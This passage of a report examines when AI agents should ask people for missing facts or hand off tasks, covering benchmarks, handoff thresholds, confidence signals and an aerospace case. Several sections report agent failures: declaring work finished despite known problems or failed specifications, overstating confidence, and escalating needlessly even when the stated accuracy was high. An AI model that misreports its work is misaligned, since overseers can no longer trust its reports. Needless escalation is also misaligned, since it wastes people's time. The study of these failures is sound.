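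There is a shortcut for facts that only remove workable plans and don't change the objective, such as a breakdown or an earlier deadline. If z₀ and z₁ are the best costs without and with the fact,

Δ = min{1, (z₁ − z₀) / |z₀|},

which here is 200 / 2,000 = 0.10. It works because any plan that is safe in both cases costs at least z₁.

Regret can greatly understate the loss to an agent that hasn't thought of the possible repair. Such an agent would choose five large buses instead of the mixed plan, and its loss would be 1, ten times the regret.

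*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels missing requirements by severity in a related benchmark. The most severe label covers facts that can change the problem itself, such as whether a delivery route has to return to its starting point. But even a fact like this may not change the best plan, and a solver can check whether it does.

### Two vehicles with earlier returns

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, aiming to minimise total distance. Vehicle 1's return deadline is 11:40 in the records but 10:00 today. The regret of a fact depends on what other facts the agent has, so the solver calculates it twice, once for an agent with only the records and once for an agent given every other hidden fact.

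| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

Vehicle 1's earlier return rules out some workable plans and adds no new ones, so the shortcut applies. A regret of 0.353 means the earlier return makes the shortest possible routes 35.3% longer. For vehicle 2, the same plan is best whether or not the 10:40 limit applies, so asking about the limit can't improve the plan. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin because it has the same form as an important fact but concerns another object. Twins help show whether an agent works out which facts matter or just asks about everything.

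The limit on ride times does not change the plan an agent makes from the records alone, but it matters once other facts have forced the vehicles onto different routes. An agent that ranks its questions only once, at the start, could fail to ask about it.

The twins are a slightly harsh test because the solver labels them using the true answers, which the agent doesn't have before it asks. If vehicle 2 had to be back by 9:00 instead of 10:40, the plan might well change, and the agent can't rule this out in advance, so asking about a twin is sometimes reasonable. The labels for some tasks account for several plausible answers, but most compare only the recorded value with the true one.

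### Two prices in a candy factory

A fact can change the result a lot without changing the decision. In another task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for a candy factory, and the records contain old prices for glucose syrup and maltose. With all the true prices, the highest possible profit is $2,800.

| Price left at its old value | Highest profit the model would show | Regret |
|---|---|---|
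| Glucose syrup | $3,250 | 0 |
| Maltose | $5,110 | 0.093 |

The true glucose-syrup price lowers the profit by $450, or about 14%, but the best blend stays the same. The factory has to pay the higher price whether or not the agent asks, so asking doesn't help in choosing a blend, though it would help someone who needed an accurate profit forecast. The true maltose price does change the best blend. It lowers the highest possible profit by 45%, but the regret is only 9.3% because most of that fall is unavoidable.

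Engineers face the same distinction when they decide what to investigate. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. An uncertain geological factor may strongly affect the chance that erosion exposes the waste without changing which site is best. A factor with a smaller effect on that chance may be more likely to change the choice, so it deserves more study.

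### Results for four models

Tang and colleagues ran each model once on all 43 tasks with a simulated operator. They then gave each model every hidden fact at the start and asked for a single plan, to separate failures to ask from failures to model and solve the problem.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts supplied | Loss of final plan |
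|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5 to 28% of their plans were infeasible. Missing information therefore caused most of the failures, although the models also had trouble solving the larger tasks. On the 17 tasks in the main group of large problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with all the facts.

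Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash asked so little that it learned only 3% of the relevant facts and none of the twins. The operator sometimes volunteered a fact, so the researchers did a second count that included only facts the agent had asked about. The gap between relevant facts and twins was still small. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, asked about 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the twins.

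On the 17 large tasks, this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. These problems contain many named flights, ships or clients, so an agent can use up its questions on objects that don't affect the plan. A sensible agent might ask about some twins, so it is more worrying that the models missed about half or more of the relevant facts.

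### Why final plans hide poor asking

After rejections, the models' losses became much more similar. Losses for GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from between 0.60 and 0.82 to between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, even though it averaged less than one question per task.

An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan has failed. If the operator says that vehicle 1 will be late, the agent can repair the route even if it never thought to ask about vehicle 1. A benchmark that scored only the final plan would credit the agent for a problem that the operator found. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to measure how well the agent asks for facts, and the final plan to measure how well it recovers after a rejection.

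The difference also matters in practice because a real dispatcher, unlike the operators in the study, can't see each plan checked against the true conditions and might approve a bad one. The first sign of trouble could then be a vehicle that comes back late.

### How people answered

To find out how people respond to an agent, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. The participants weren't experts in these fields, so the researchers gave them the hidden notes, the plan check and an optional tool that pointed to the relevant note, so that they could answer as easily as an expert would.

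The participants' 321 replies were usually short and disclosed about 1.4 notes each. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact the agent needed. A default simulated user, a language model with the same notes and a single prompt, left out that fact in only 7% of such replies. The researchers don't report how many replies followed a wrong plan. The first plan was infeasible in 26 of the 79 sessions, so the 43% may come from only a few dozen replies.

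Whether the operator was simulated or human also affected the plans. The first plan was infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the default simulated user and 32.9% of sessions with people. The final plan was infeasible in 6.1% of runs with the simulated user and 7.6% of sessions with people. The simulated user therefore made the agent look worse at asking for the facts it needed, but slightly better at recovering from an infeasible first plan.

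Simulated users have distorted tests of customer-service agents too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, which tended to supply more details at once and complain less. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The San Francisco results also came from simulated users, so they may be distorted in the same way.

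### A simulated operator based on real replies

Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build CalOp, a more realistic simulated operator, and tested the four models with it. For each reply, ordinary code first decides how CalOp will react, such as whether it rejects a plan outright or adds a hint, based on how often nine of the participants reacted in each way. A language model then selects the notes that the agent asked about in its message, and a second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

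CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, compared with 43% for people. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, its average difference from people was about half that of the default simulated user. This comparison included the participants whose replies were used to set CalOp's rates, so it isn't an independent test.

CalOp's answers were also mostly accurate, with 1.1% wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked about every note reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. In the one failure, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't explain that it made someone unavailable.

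It is less clear that agents plan with a simulated user as they would with real people. The final plans were about equally good with real people, CalOp and the default simulated user, and the differences were too small to show which simulator was closer to people. The first plans may differ more. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 16 of 24 first plans (67%) on the easy, medium and hard tasks were infeasible with CalOp, about twice the rate in the human sessions. The two tests used different solvers and slightly different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the 58 to 98% failure rates may overstate how often first plans made with real people would fail. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this effect would take a matched test with human operators.

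### When the reply doesn't contain the fact

A person may not give the agent the answer it needs. The 43% figure comes from replies to wrong plans, so it applies most directly to systems that ask a person to approve a plan. The reviewer may correctly reject the plan without explaining why.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied how several agents should share one person's attention. In their model, an agent can search old records, ask the person, or continue with other work while it waits. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while the agent does that work. But the model assumes that every answer is correct and settles the question. If the person replies only "that won't work", the agent has used some of their attention and still lacks the fact it needed.

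A harness could handle this by keeping a list of open questions. It would close a question only when the reply includes something the agent can enter in the model, such as a time, a limit or the name of an unavailable vehicle. If the dispatcher rejects a plan without saying why, the agent should ask about a specific part of it, such as when vehicle 1 has to be back, before trying another route. It could then repeat the new limit so the dispatcher can correct any misunderstanding. If the dispatcher doesn't know the answer, the agent needs to find someone who does.

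### Estimating which questions matter

The regret labels come from a reference model that contains all the hidden facts. A real agent doesn't have this model, but it can use its own to estimate which facts could change the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks its questions by regret but haven't tested one.

An agent can start with sensitivity analysis, which takes little effort. JuMP's *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program* shows how optimisation software can report the amount a cost can change before a different solution becomes best. In the bus example, three large and four small buses remain the best plan until the price of a large bus rises from $400 to more than $500 a day, when small buses become cheaper per seat. An agent therefore needs to ask about a price increase only if it could plausibly take the price above $500. An increase to $450 would add $150 to the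 bill but wouldn't change the plan.

For a limit, the test is how much of it the plan leaves unused. The plan already uses all three large buses, so losing even one would change it. If the district has 12 small buses and the plan uses four, it could lose eight without any effect. These sensitivity reports apply to linear programs, so they don't directly cover problems with whole-number or yes-or-no choices. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, from the documentation of a commercial optimiser, also warns that the common method can mislead when several solutions are equally good, because the ranges depend on which one the solver returns.

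A stable solution doesn't mean that a plan is safe, either. Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, give the example of a furniture company that should make desks and tables but no chairs, whatever the demand. But if the company makes enough for average demand, expecting a profit of $4,165, and demand turns out to be low, it loses $6,035. Sensitivity analysis finds the best plan for each level of demand, so it doesn't show how a plan made for one level would perform at another.

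An agent can estimate regret more closely by testing its current plan directly. It would make one plausible change to its model, such as an earlier return for vehicle 1, then check whether the plan still works and how much worse it is than the best plan for the changed model. If the current plan is still the best, the agent can skip that question for now. Otherwise, it could look for a compromise that works in both cases, or ask the dispatcher. It should repeat the test after each answer, because a new fact can make other facts important, as happened with the limit on ride times.

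In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) built an agent that varies the numbers it had to guess, solves the model again and uses the results to choose its next question. On one set of problems, asking questions raised the share with the correct objective value from 16.3% to 87.6%. But ranking the possible questions by these results made almost no difference. The average across seven sets of problems was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it.

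One possible reason is that the agent could ask up to 30 questions and needed fewer than six on average, so the order hardly mattered. The simulated user also gave an exact value every time. The ranking gives the most weight to changes in the objective value, so it could place the glucose-syrup price near the top. A ranking based on changes to the plan might do better when the agent can ask only a few questions.

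Regret also doesn't depend on how likely a fact is. In the bus example, suppose the agent thinks the probability is q that two large buses are in for repair. The plan with five large buses has an expected loss of q, and the mixed plan has an expected loss of 0.10(1 − q). Asking would bring the loss to zero, so the question is worth the smaller of these two losses. That is 0.01 if q is 1% and 0.05 if q is 50%, whereas the regret is 0.10 in both cases.

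*Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) proposed this kind of measure for medical decisions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by weighing the expected benefit of a question against the effort it takes to answer. The agent needs probabilities, which could be estimated from sources such as past breakdowns, and a poor estimate could lead it to skip an important question. To calculate regret, it needs only a list of possibilities. An agent can also use regret to decide when to stop asking. The system in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) asks about the value most likely to reduce regret and stops once the remaining regret is acceptable.

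All these methods depend on someone thinking of the possible change. An agent can easily vary a return time that is already in its model, but it may not come up with a 25-minute limit on rides. Outside the Ask2Decide benchmark, it can also ask the dispatcher an open question, such as whether anything is different today. The benchmark's operators had to refuse such questions, so the results don't show how much a real dispatcher would reveal.

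## Rules for when an agent should stop and ask

The planning agents in Ask2Decide often failed to ask for facts that would have changed their plans. A benchmark published in April 2026 measured the same weakness in software agents on a larger set of tasks. A harness could use a rule that weighs the risk of a mistake against the time a person would spend answering, instead of relying on the agent's judgement. Such a rule is easy to write but needs a realistic estimate of the agent's chance of being right.

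### Gaps planted in software and database tasks

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve and hid information that each one needed. In half of the tasks, the agent changes the code of a real software project, and in the other half it answers a question by writing a database query. None of these are engineering tasks, so the scores don't show how often a simulation agent would ask for help.

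Each task contains three to five gaps, called blockers, of three types:

| Type | Share of blockers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people define the region differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | A question asks about northern California schools but names southern California ones |

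The agent can send questions to a simulated person, who supplies the missing information if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Reviewers rejected blockers that an experienced developer could guess. To pass a task, an agent must resolve every blocker in it.

Many of the gaps that block an agent appear only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of these blockers when it had full access to the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

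Ask-F1 scores how well an agent asks. Precision, P, is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall, R, is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking five questions has a precision and recall of 80%, so its Ask-F1 is also 80%. If it asks 50 questions to resolve the same four, its precision falls to 8% and its Ask-F1 to 14.5%.

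The four main models reached a Pass@3 of 75–89% with complete information and 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. The table shows the second condition in more detail.

| Model | Database: recall / precision | Database: Pass@3 | Software: recall / precision | Software: Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 54% | 39% | 35% / 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 35% | 36% / 48% | 5% |
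| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 54% | 17% | 27% / 52% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 14% / 55% | 5% | 24% / 57% | 2% |

Two later models, GPT-5.5 (29%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (27%), did slightly better overall. Part of the drop comes from requiring agents to resolve every blocker. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and those chances were independent, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts.

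The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In one task, GPT-5.4 used a database column that did not exist, according to the supplied notes. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A harness could block any submission that follows such a statement, but this wouldn't help when the agent hasn't detected a problem.

### Training a model to ask

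Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

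Each version asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers and passed more tasks of the kind it had trained on. It also improved on the other kind, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill. But both kinds of task used the same question tool and always contained several blockers, so the model may partly have learned to expect gaps. The experiment doesn't show whether it would ask an engineer sensible questions, or avoid asking when nothing was missing.

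The points also set a price on the person's time. In a task with four blockers, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point at the end, and a useless one costs 0.1. If r is the chance that a question is useful, asking pays when

0.55r > 0.1(1 − r),

which means whenever r is above about 15%. A busy engineer might find that too low.

### A threshold for handing off

The same reasoning gives a rule for handing over a whole task. Let p be the agent's chance of being right and q the person's. A right result is worth V, a wrong one loses L, and the person costs c. The expected values are

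pV − (1 − p)L if the agent finishes the task

qV − (1 − q)L − c if the person takes over.

The handoff is worth more when

p < q − c / (V + L).

Here V + L is the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, so c/(V + L) is the increase in the chance of success at which involving a person breaks even.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer is right 98% of the time and costs $1,000. If V + L is $50,000, the agent should hand off when p is below 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If V + L is $4,000, the threshold falls to 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73. An agent that is right 90% of the time should hand off in the first case and finish the task itself in the second. If V + L is below about $1,020, the engineer is never worth the cost.

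In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use a simpler version in which the person is always right and a right result has no value of its own, so the threshold is 1 − c/L. They gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in each case, and asked whether to act or escalate. They used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

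These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, which tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. If a company doesn't set a threshold, the model's implicit one applies.

The researchers then told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. With this information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. After training on worked examples, a small Qwen model was right in almost every case, but the prompt still gave the prediction's accuracy (p), so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A harness can do the same arithmetic without training, but it also needs a value for p.

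### Updating the estimate during a run

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) proposes a way to update p while a model works. In this system, called Bayesian self-escalation, a small model can hand over to a stronger model, rather than to a person, partway through an answer.

At each step, the system reads a signal such as how uncertain the small model is about its next token. It then updates the odds of success, p/(1 − p), with Bayes' rule:

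new odds = old odds × (probability of the signal in successful runs / its probability in failed runs).

The system estimates these probabilities from past runs with known outcomes. In Shaikh's simulation, p starts at 0.60, so the odds of success are 1.5. A signal of 0.6 is 2.25 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one, so it lowers the odds to 0.67 and p to 0.40. A signal of 0.4 has the opposite effect and raises p to 0.77.

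At the last step, the system hands over if p is below q − c/L, which is the rule above with V set to zero. At earlier steps it can also wait, which takes some computing time but provides another signal that may make the handover unnecessary. The optimal-stopping method finds the best threshold for each step by working backwards from the last one. Shaikh proves that handing over whenever p falls below that step's threshold is the best possible policy if the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, though real signals usually aren't.

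In the simulation, the stronger model is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. The best threshold for the small model's probability of being right, below which it hands over, rises from 0.02 to 0.08 during the run, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step. When gathering more evidence adds so little penalty, the small model should hand over early only if it is almost certain to fail.

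| Simulated policy | Correct answers | Tasks handed over | Average computing and handover cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the value of later evidence | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the run, so the small model handed over almost immediately. An engineering agent faces a similar choice before a twelve-hour simulation. If it is already uncertain about the setup, it should ask before starting.

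Shaikh also tested the idea with two Qwen coding models on 257 short Python problems, using a constant threshold instead of the optimal-stopping schedule. The small model solved 62.3% of the problems alone, and the larger one solved 80.9%. When the small model could hand over to the larger one, they solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer.

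Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding gave similar accuracy but used about 40% more tokens. Shaikh reports that handing over early needed no more computing than running the small model alone. But that comparison counts tokens from both models equally, and each token from the larger model takes more computation.

In this test, the larger model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed (56%), well below its overall success rate. The tasks that reach a person may also be harder than average, so q should be the person's success rate on those tasks. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that evaluations should include human review because a handoff rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases afterwards.

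The estimate of p was also weakest at the start, when handing over would save the most. AUROC, a common measure of such estimates, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. In Shaikh's test, AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that early uncertainty does not predict failure in longer agent tasks either.

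### An agent that never asks

Now suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.99 on every task but is right only 77% of the time. Its reported confidence is above both thresholds in the illustration, so it never hands off. For the $4,000 task, this happens to be the right choice, because 0.77 is above 0.73. For the $50,000 task, each missed handoff costs an average of

(0.98 − 0.77) × $50,000 − $1,000 = $9,500.

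Bayesian updating doesn't solve the problem. A p of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so to bring p down to 0.75 the system would need evidence 33 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. The evidence can also mislead. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs in the simulation produce the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and handovers fell from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help.

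Real agents can be even more overconfident than the one in this example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether they would solve 100 software tasks. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks.

A harness could correct the 0.99 agent by replacing every estimate with 0.77. The agent would then be well calibrated, but the rule would hand off all the $50,000 tasks and none of the $4,000 ones, because the estimate would be the same for good and bad results. A useful signal therefore has to separate likely successes from likely failures as well as give the right average.

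### Confidence, token probabilities and repeated runs

The easiest signal to get is the agent's stated confidence. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models by having them write code for mechanical parts such as flanges and brackets, then measuring the finished shapes. When the models answered in a single response, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported an average confidence of 0.99 and was right 36% of the time, while Qwen3.7-Max reported 1.00 and was right 85% of the time. Their confidence scores were too close to show which model was more reliable.

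Agents in other fields show the same problem. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps an agent had taken.

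But low confidence can still be informative. In *EET* (2026), software changes that a model rated above 90 out of 100 passed their tests 64–93% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Those rated below 40 passed 9–14% of the time. A harness could therefore hand off to a human when the rating is low, without taking a high rating as sufficient reason to continue.

How a harness asks for the rating also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got more realistic estimates by telling a reviewing model to look for bugs before judging the work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.24, and the reviewer seemed to get better at telling good work from bad. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple correction could have done that better.

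Training can also help an agent predict when it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small model for predicting whether it would finish household tasks, text games and online shopping tasks. On recorded runs, its AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, so some of the gain may reflect how far a run had got. The trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

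Token probabilities come from the model's calculations, not from its stated confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports that, in question-answering tests on one small model, token probabilities predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80, while stated confidence was close to guessing. Averaging the probabilities over the whole response instead of just the answer lowered the AUROC to 0.64. An engineering script has no single short answer to isolate, and many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. In Hathidara's experiment, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence before training but worse afterwards.

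A separate classifier that read the model's internal state did best in Alves and Vermeersch's test, with an AUROC of about 0.88. It needs access to the model and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

A harness can also run the task several times and hand off if the results disagree. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 10% of coding answers with the most agreement across ten attempts were 87% correct, compared with 90% for the 10% with the highest stated confidence. A method based on the model's past experience reached 98%. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), disagreement between diagnoses of Wi-Fi faults indicated ambiguous evidence but could not be used to correct errors.

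Disagreement between runs is still useful when a request has several readings, because different runs may follow different ones. But if every run uses the same wrong default value, they will produce the same wrong result. Running ten long simulations may also cost more than asking an engineer.

### External checks and fixed categories

A failed external check doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment of its work. In the mechanical-parts test, Rodrigues and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 156 attempts each. In the first, the model wrote each part in a single response. In the second, the harness measured the part and didn't let the agent declare it finished until the agent had received the measurements of its final version. The third used a separate checker, played by the same model. A silent failure here is a valid shape that the agent or checker declared finished although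 it didn't meet the specification.

| Arrangement | Declared finished | Silent failures | Correct parts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 153 | 22 | 2 |
| Required measurement | 126 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate checker | 89 | 4 | 11 |

Requiring measurement led to nearly as few silent failures as using the separate checker, and it didn't hold back any correct parts. When agents received the same measurements but could declare a new version finished before it had been measured, there were 14 silent failures instead of five, and the share of "finished" parts that were correct fell from 96% to 68%. The difference in silent failures could be due to chance, but the drop in the share of correct parts is much stronger evidence that seeing the measurements wasn't enough by itself.

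One of the remaining failures shows how a harness could combine signals. An agent made a bushing, a hollow cylinder, whose hole went only 15 mm into a 30 mm part. It noted the problem, reported a confidence of 0.60 and declared the part finished. A harness with a confidence threshold of 0.73 would have handed the part to a person.

Thirteen of the 31 silent failures came from one bracket whose description had two possible readings. The grader accepted one reading and the human expert preferred the other. Measuring the part can't settle such a dispute, but asking which reading was intended could.

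The healthcare test also supports using external signals. Letting stated confidence alone control handoffs changed no decisions for any of the five models. Checks on the state of the workflow did as well as the full system for four models and better for the fifth.

A company can also name categories of task that always need a person, such as approving a part whose failure could injure someone. This avoids estimating p, but someone has to define the categories well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether agents ask permission before actions such as deleting files. A keyword rule agreed with human judgements more often than eight of ten models did. But its output changed in only nine of 48 pairs of cases that differed in one important detail, such as whether the user could undo the action. An engineering rule that looked for the word "safety" could also miss such details.

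Explicit rules work better when the agent only has to apply them. In Pochampally's tests, three models followed written policies with 97–100% accuracy. Without such rules, all ten models stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The harness should enforce a mandatory handoff itself, because an agent's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what it will do.

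### Missed and needless handoffs

A harness that hands off more often will miss fewer mistakes but interrupt people more. The handoff rule shows how much each error costs. This table uses the same invented figures as before:

| V + L | Missed handoff: the agent is right 60% of the time | Needless handoff: the agent is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $18,000 | $500 |
| $4,000 | $520 | $960 |

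Many needless handoffs are worth accepting to avoid one missed handoff on an expensive task, but fewer are worth accepting on a cheap one. A single company-wide threshold would therefore suit some tasks badly.

Models don't reliably make this trade-off themselves. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could ask an expert for help, but the penalty for asking was so large that it always lowered their score. They still asked in 20% to 96% of cases. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), raising the penalty for wrong answers did not make models decline more questions.

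Overestimating a model's error rate can also waste reviewers' time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), people reviewed a model's classification of patients' treatments until the estimated share of remaining errors fell below 5%. If the estimate had been based on the model's stated confidence, they would have had to review 84% of the patients, although the true error rate had already fallen below 5% after about 63%.

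The cost of a handoff, c, also depends on when it happens. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a customer service field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When staff took over because the agent couldn't handle a problem, they could generally make up for its limitations, but the chats took 19% longer than comparable ones handled by people throughout. When staff took over after the customer had become upset, the chats took 41% longer and staff were much less able to restore the quality of service. An engineer who receives a task after ten failed repairs may also have to undo some of them first, so a retry limit affects c as well as the number of handoffs.

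An agent's record on similar tasks may be a better source for p than anything it reports about itself. In the mechanical-parts test, agents declared 126 parts finished after seeing the required measurements, and 121 of those (96%) were correct. That is right at the threshold for the $50,000 task. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 98%, so this record isn't enough to decide whether to hand off.

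An agent needs a lot of evidence to clear a high threshold. With the Wilson method used for the GEOS results, it would need 93 successes in a row before the lower end of the confidence interval passed 0.96, but only 11 to pass 0.73. Those successes would also have to come from tasks like the new one, and someone would have to check each result independently.

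## Engineers supervising an agent at an aerospace manufacturer

A handoff protects people only if the person receiving the work can find the mistakes in it. In the *DUCTILE* project, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues gave an agent a structural analysis task at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet engine parts, and had two of the company's engineers supervise it. The agent succeeded every time, both with the engineers and in ten additional runs without them. Ten runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable, and because the agent made no mistakes, the supervised sessions don't show whether either engineer would have caught one.

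### Four changes in a delivery of loads

The task involved a turbine rear structure, a frame at the back of a jet engine. The engine's manufacturer keeps the model of the whole engine and sends GKN the loads the frame must carry. In the test, a design change in a neighbouring part produced new loads, but the frame's shape, mesh and method of analysis stayed the same. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to follow the company's written procedure and use its Python tool to turn the new loads into input for the solver.

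The delivery differed from the previous one in four ways. The team chose these as typical of the changes that take up engineers' time.

| Change | Effect on a script written for the old delivery | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The file is in YAML instead of JSON, another text format for data | The script can't read it | Converted the file |
| The loads are in imperial units instead of SI | Silent error | Converted the units |
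| The points that receive the loads are called "right" and "left" instead of "port" and "starboard" | The finite element run fails later | Matched the new names to the old ones |
| All forces in the x direction need a correction factor of 1.04 | Silent error | Applied the factor |

The two silent errors differ greatly in size. If a script read pounds-force as newtons, the forces would be too small by a factor of 4.4, as in the cantilever example. The task ends by listing new loads that exceed those in the previous analysis. With this error, very few probably would, so the list would look reassuring. Leaving out the correction factor would make the forces only 3.8% too small, which an engineer is unlikely to notice from the numbers. The agent knew about the factor because the task description specified it.

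Mishandling changed names can also cause a silent error. Starboard is on the right only for someone facing forward. If the agent had matched the names the other way round, the solver would have accepted them and put the loads on the wrong sides.

### Delegating the task or taking it step by step

Both engineers had the same task and agent, and they could check the work however they liked. The first engineer was used to working with agents and delegated the whole task. The agent read the documents and data, found all four changes and proposed a seven-step plan, which the engineer approved. It then wrote and ran a script that produced six solver input files, a table of the extreme loads and the comparison with the previous analysis. The engineer inspected the script and the files after the agent had finished.

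The second engineer was new to agents and asked for one step at a time. The agent read the inputs, then processed a single load case, and the engineer checked each result before requesting the next step. This engineer learned how the tool worked and got the same output as the first engineer.

When engineers delegate the whole task, they mainly review the plan and the finished files. They have to notice anything missing from the plan, such as a correction factor the agent overlooked. If they supervise each step instead, they may catch a wrong unit in the first load case before it affects the others, but they have to pay attention throughout the task.

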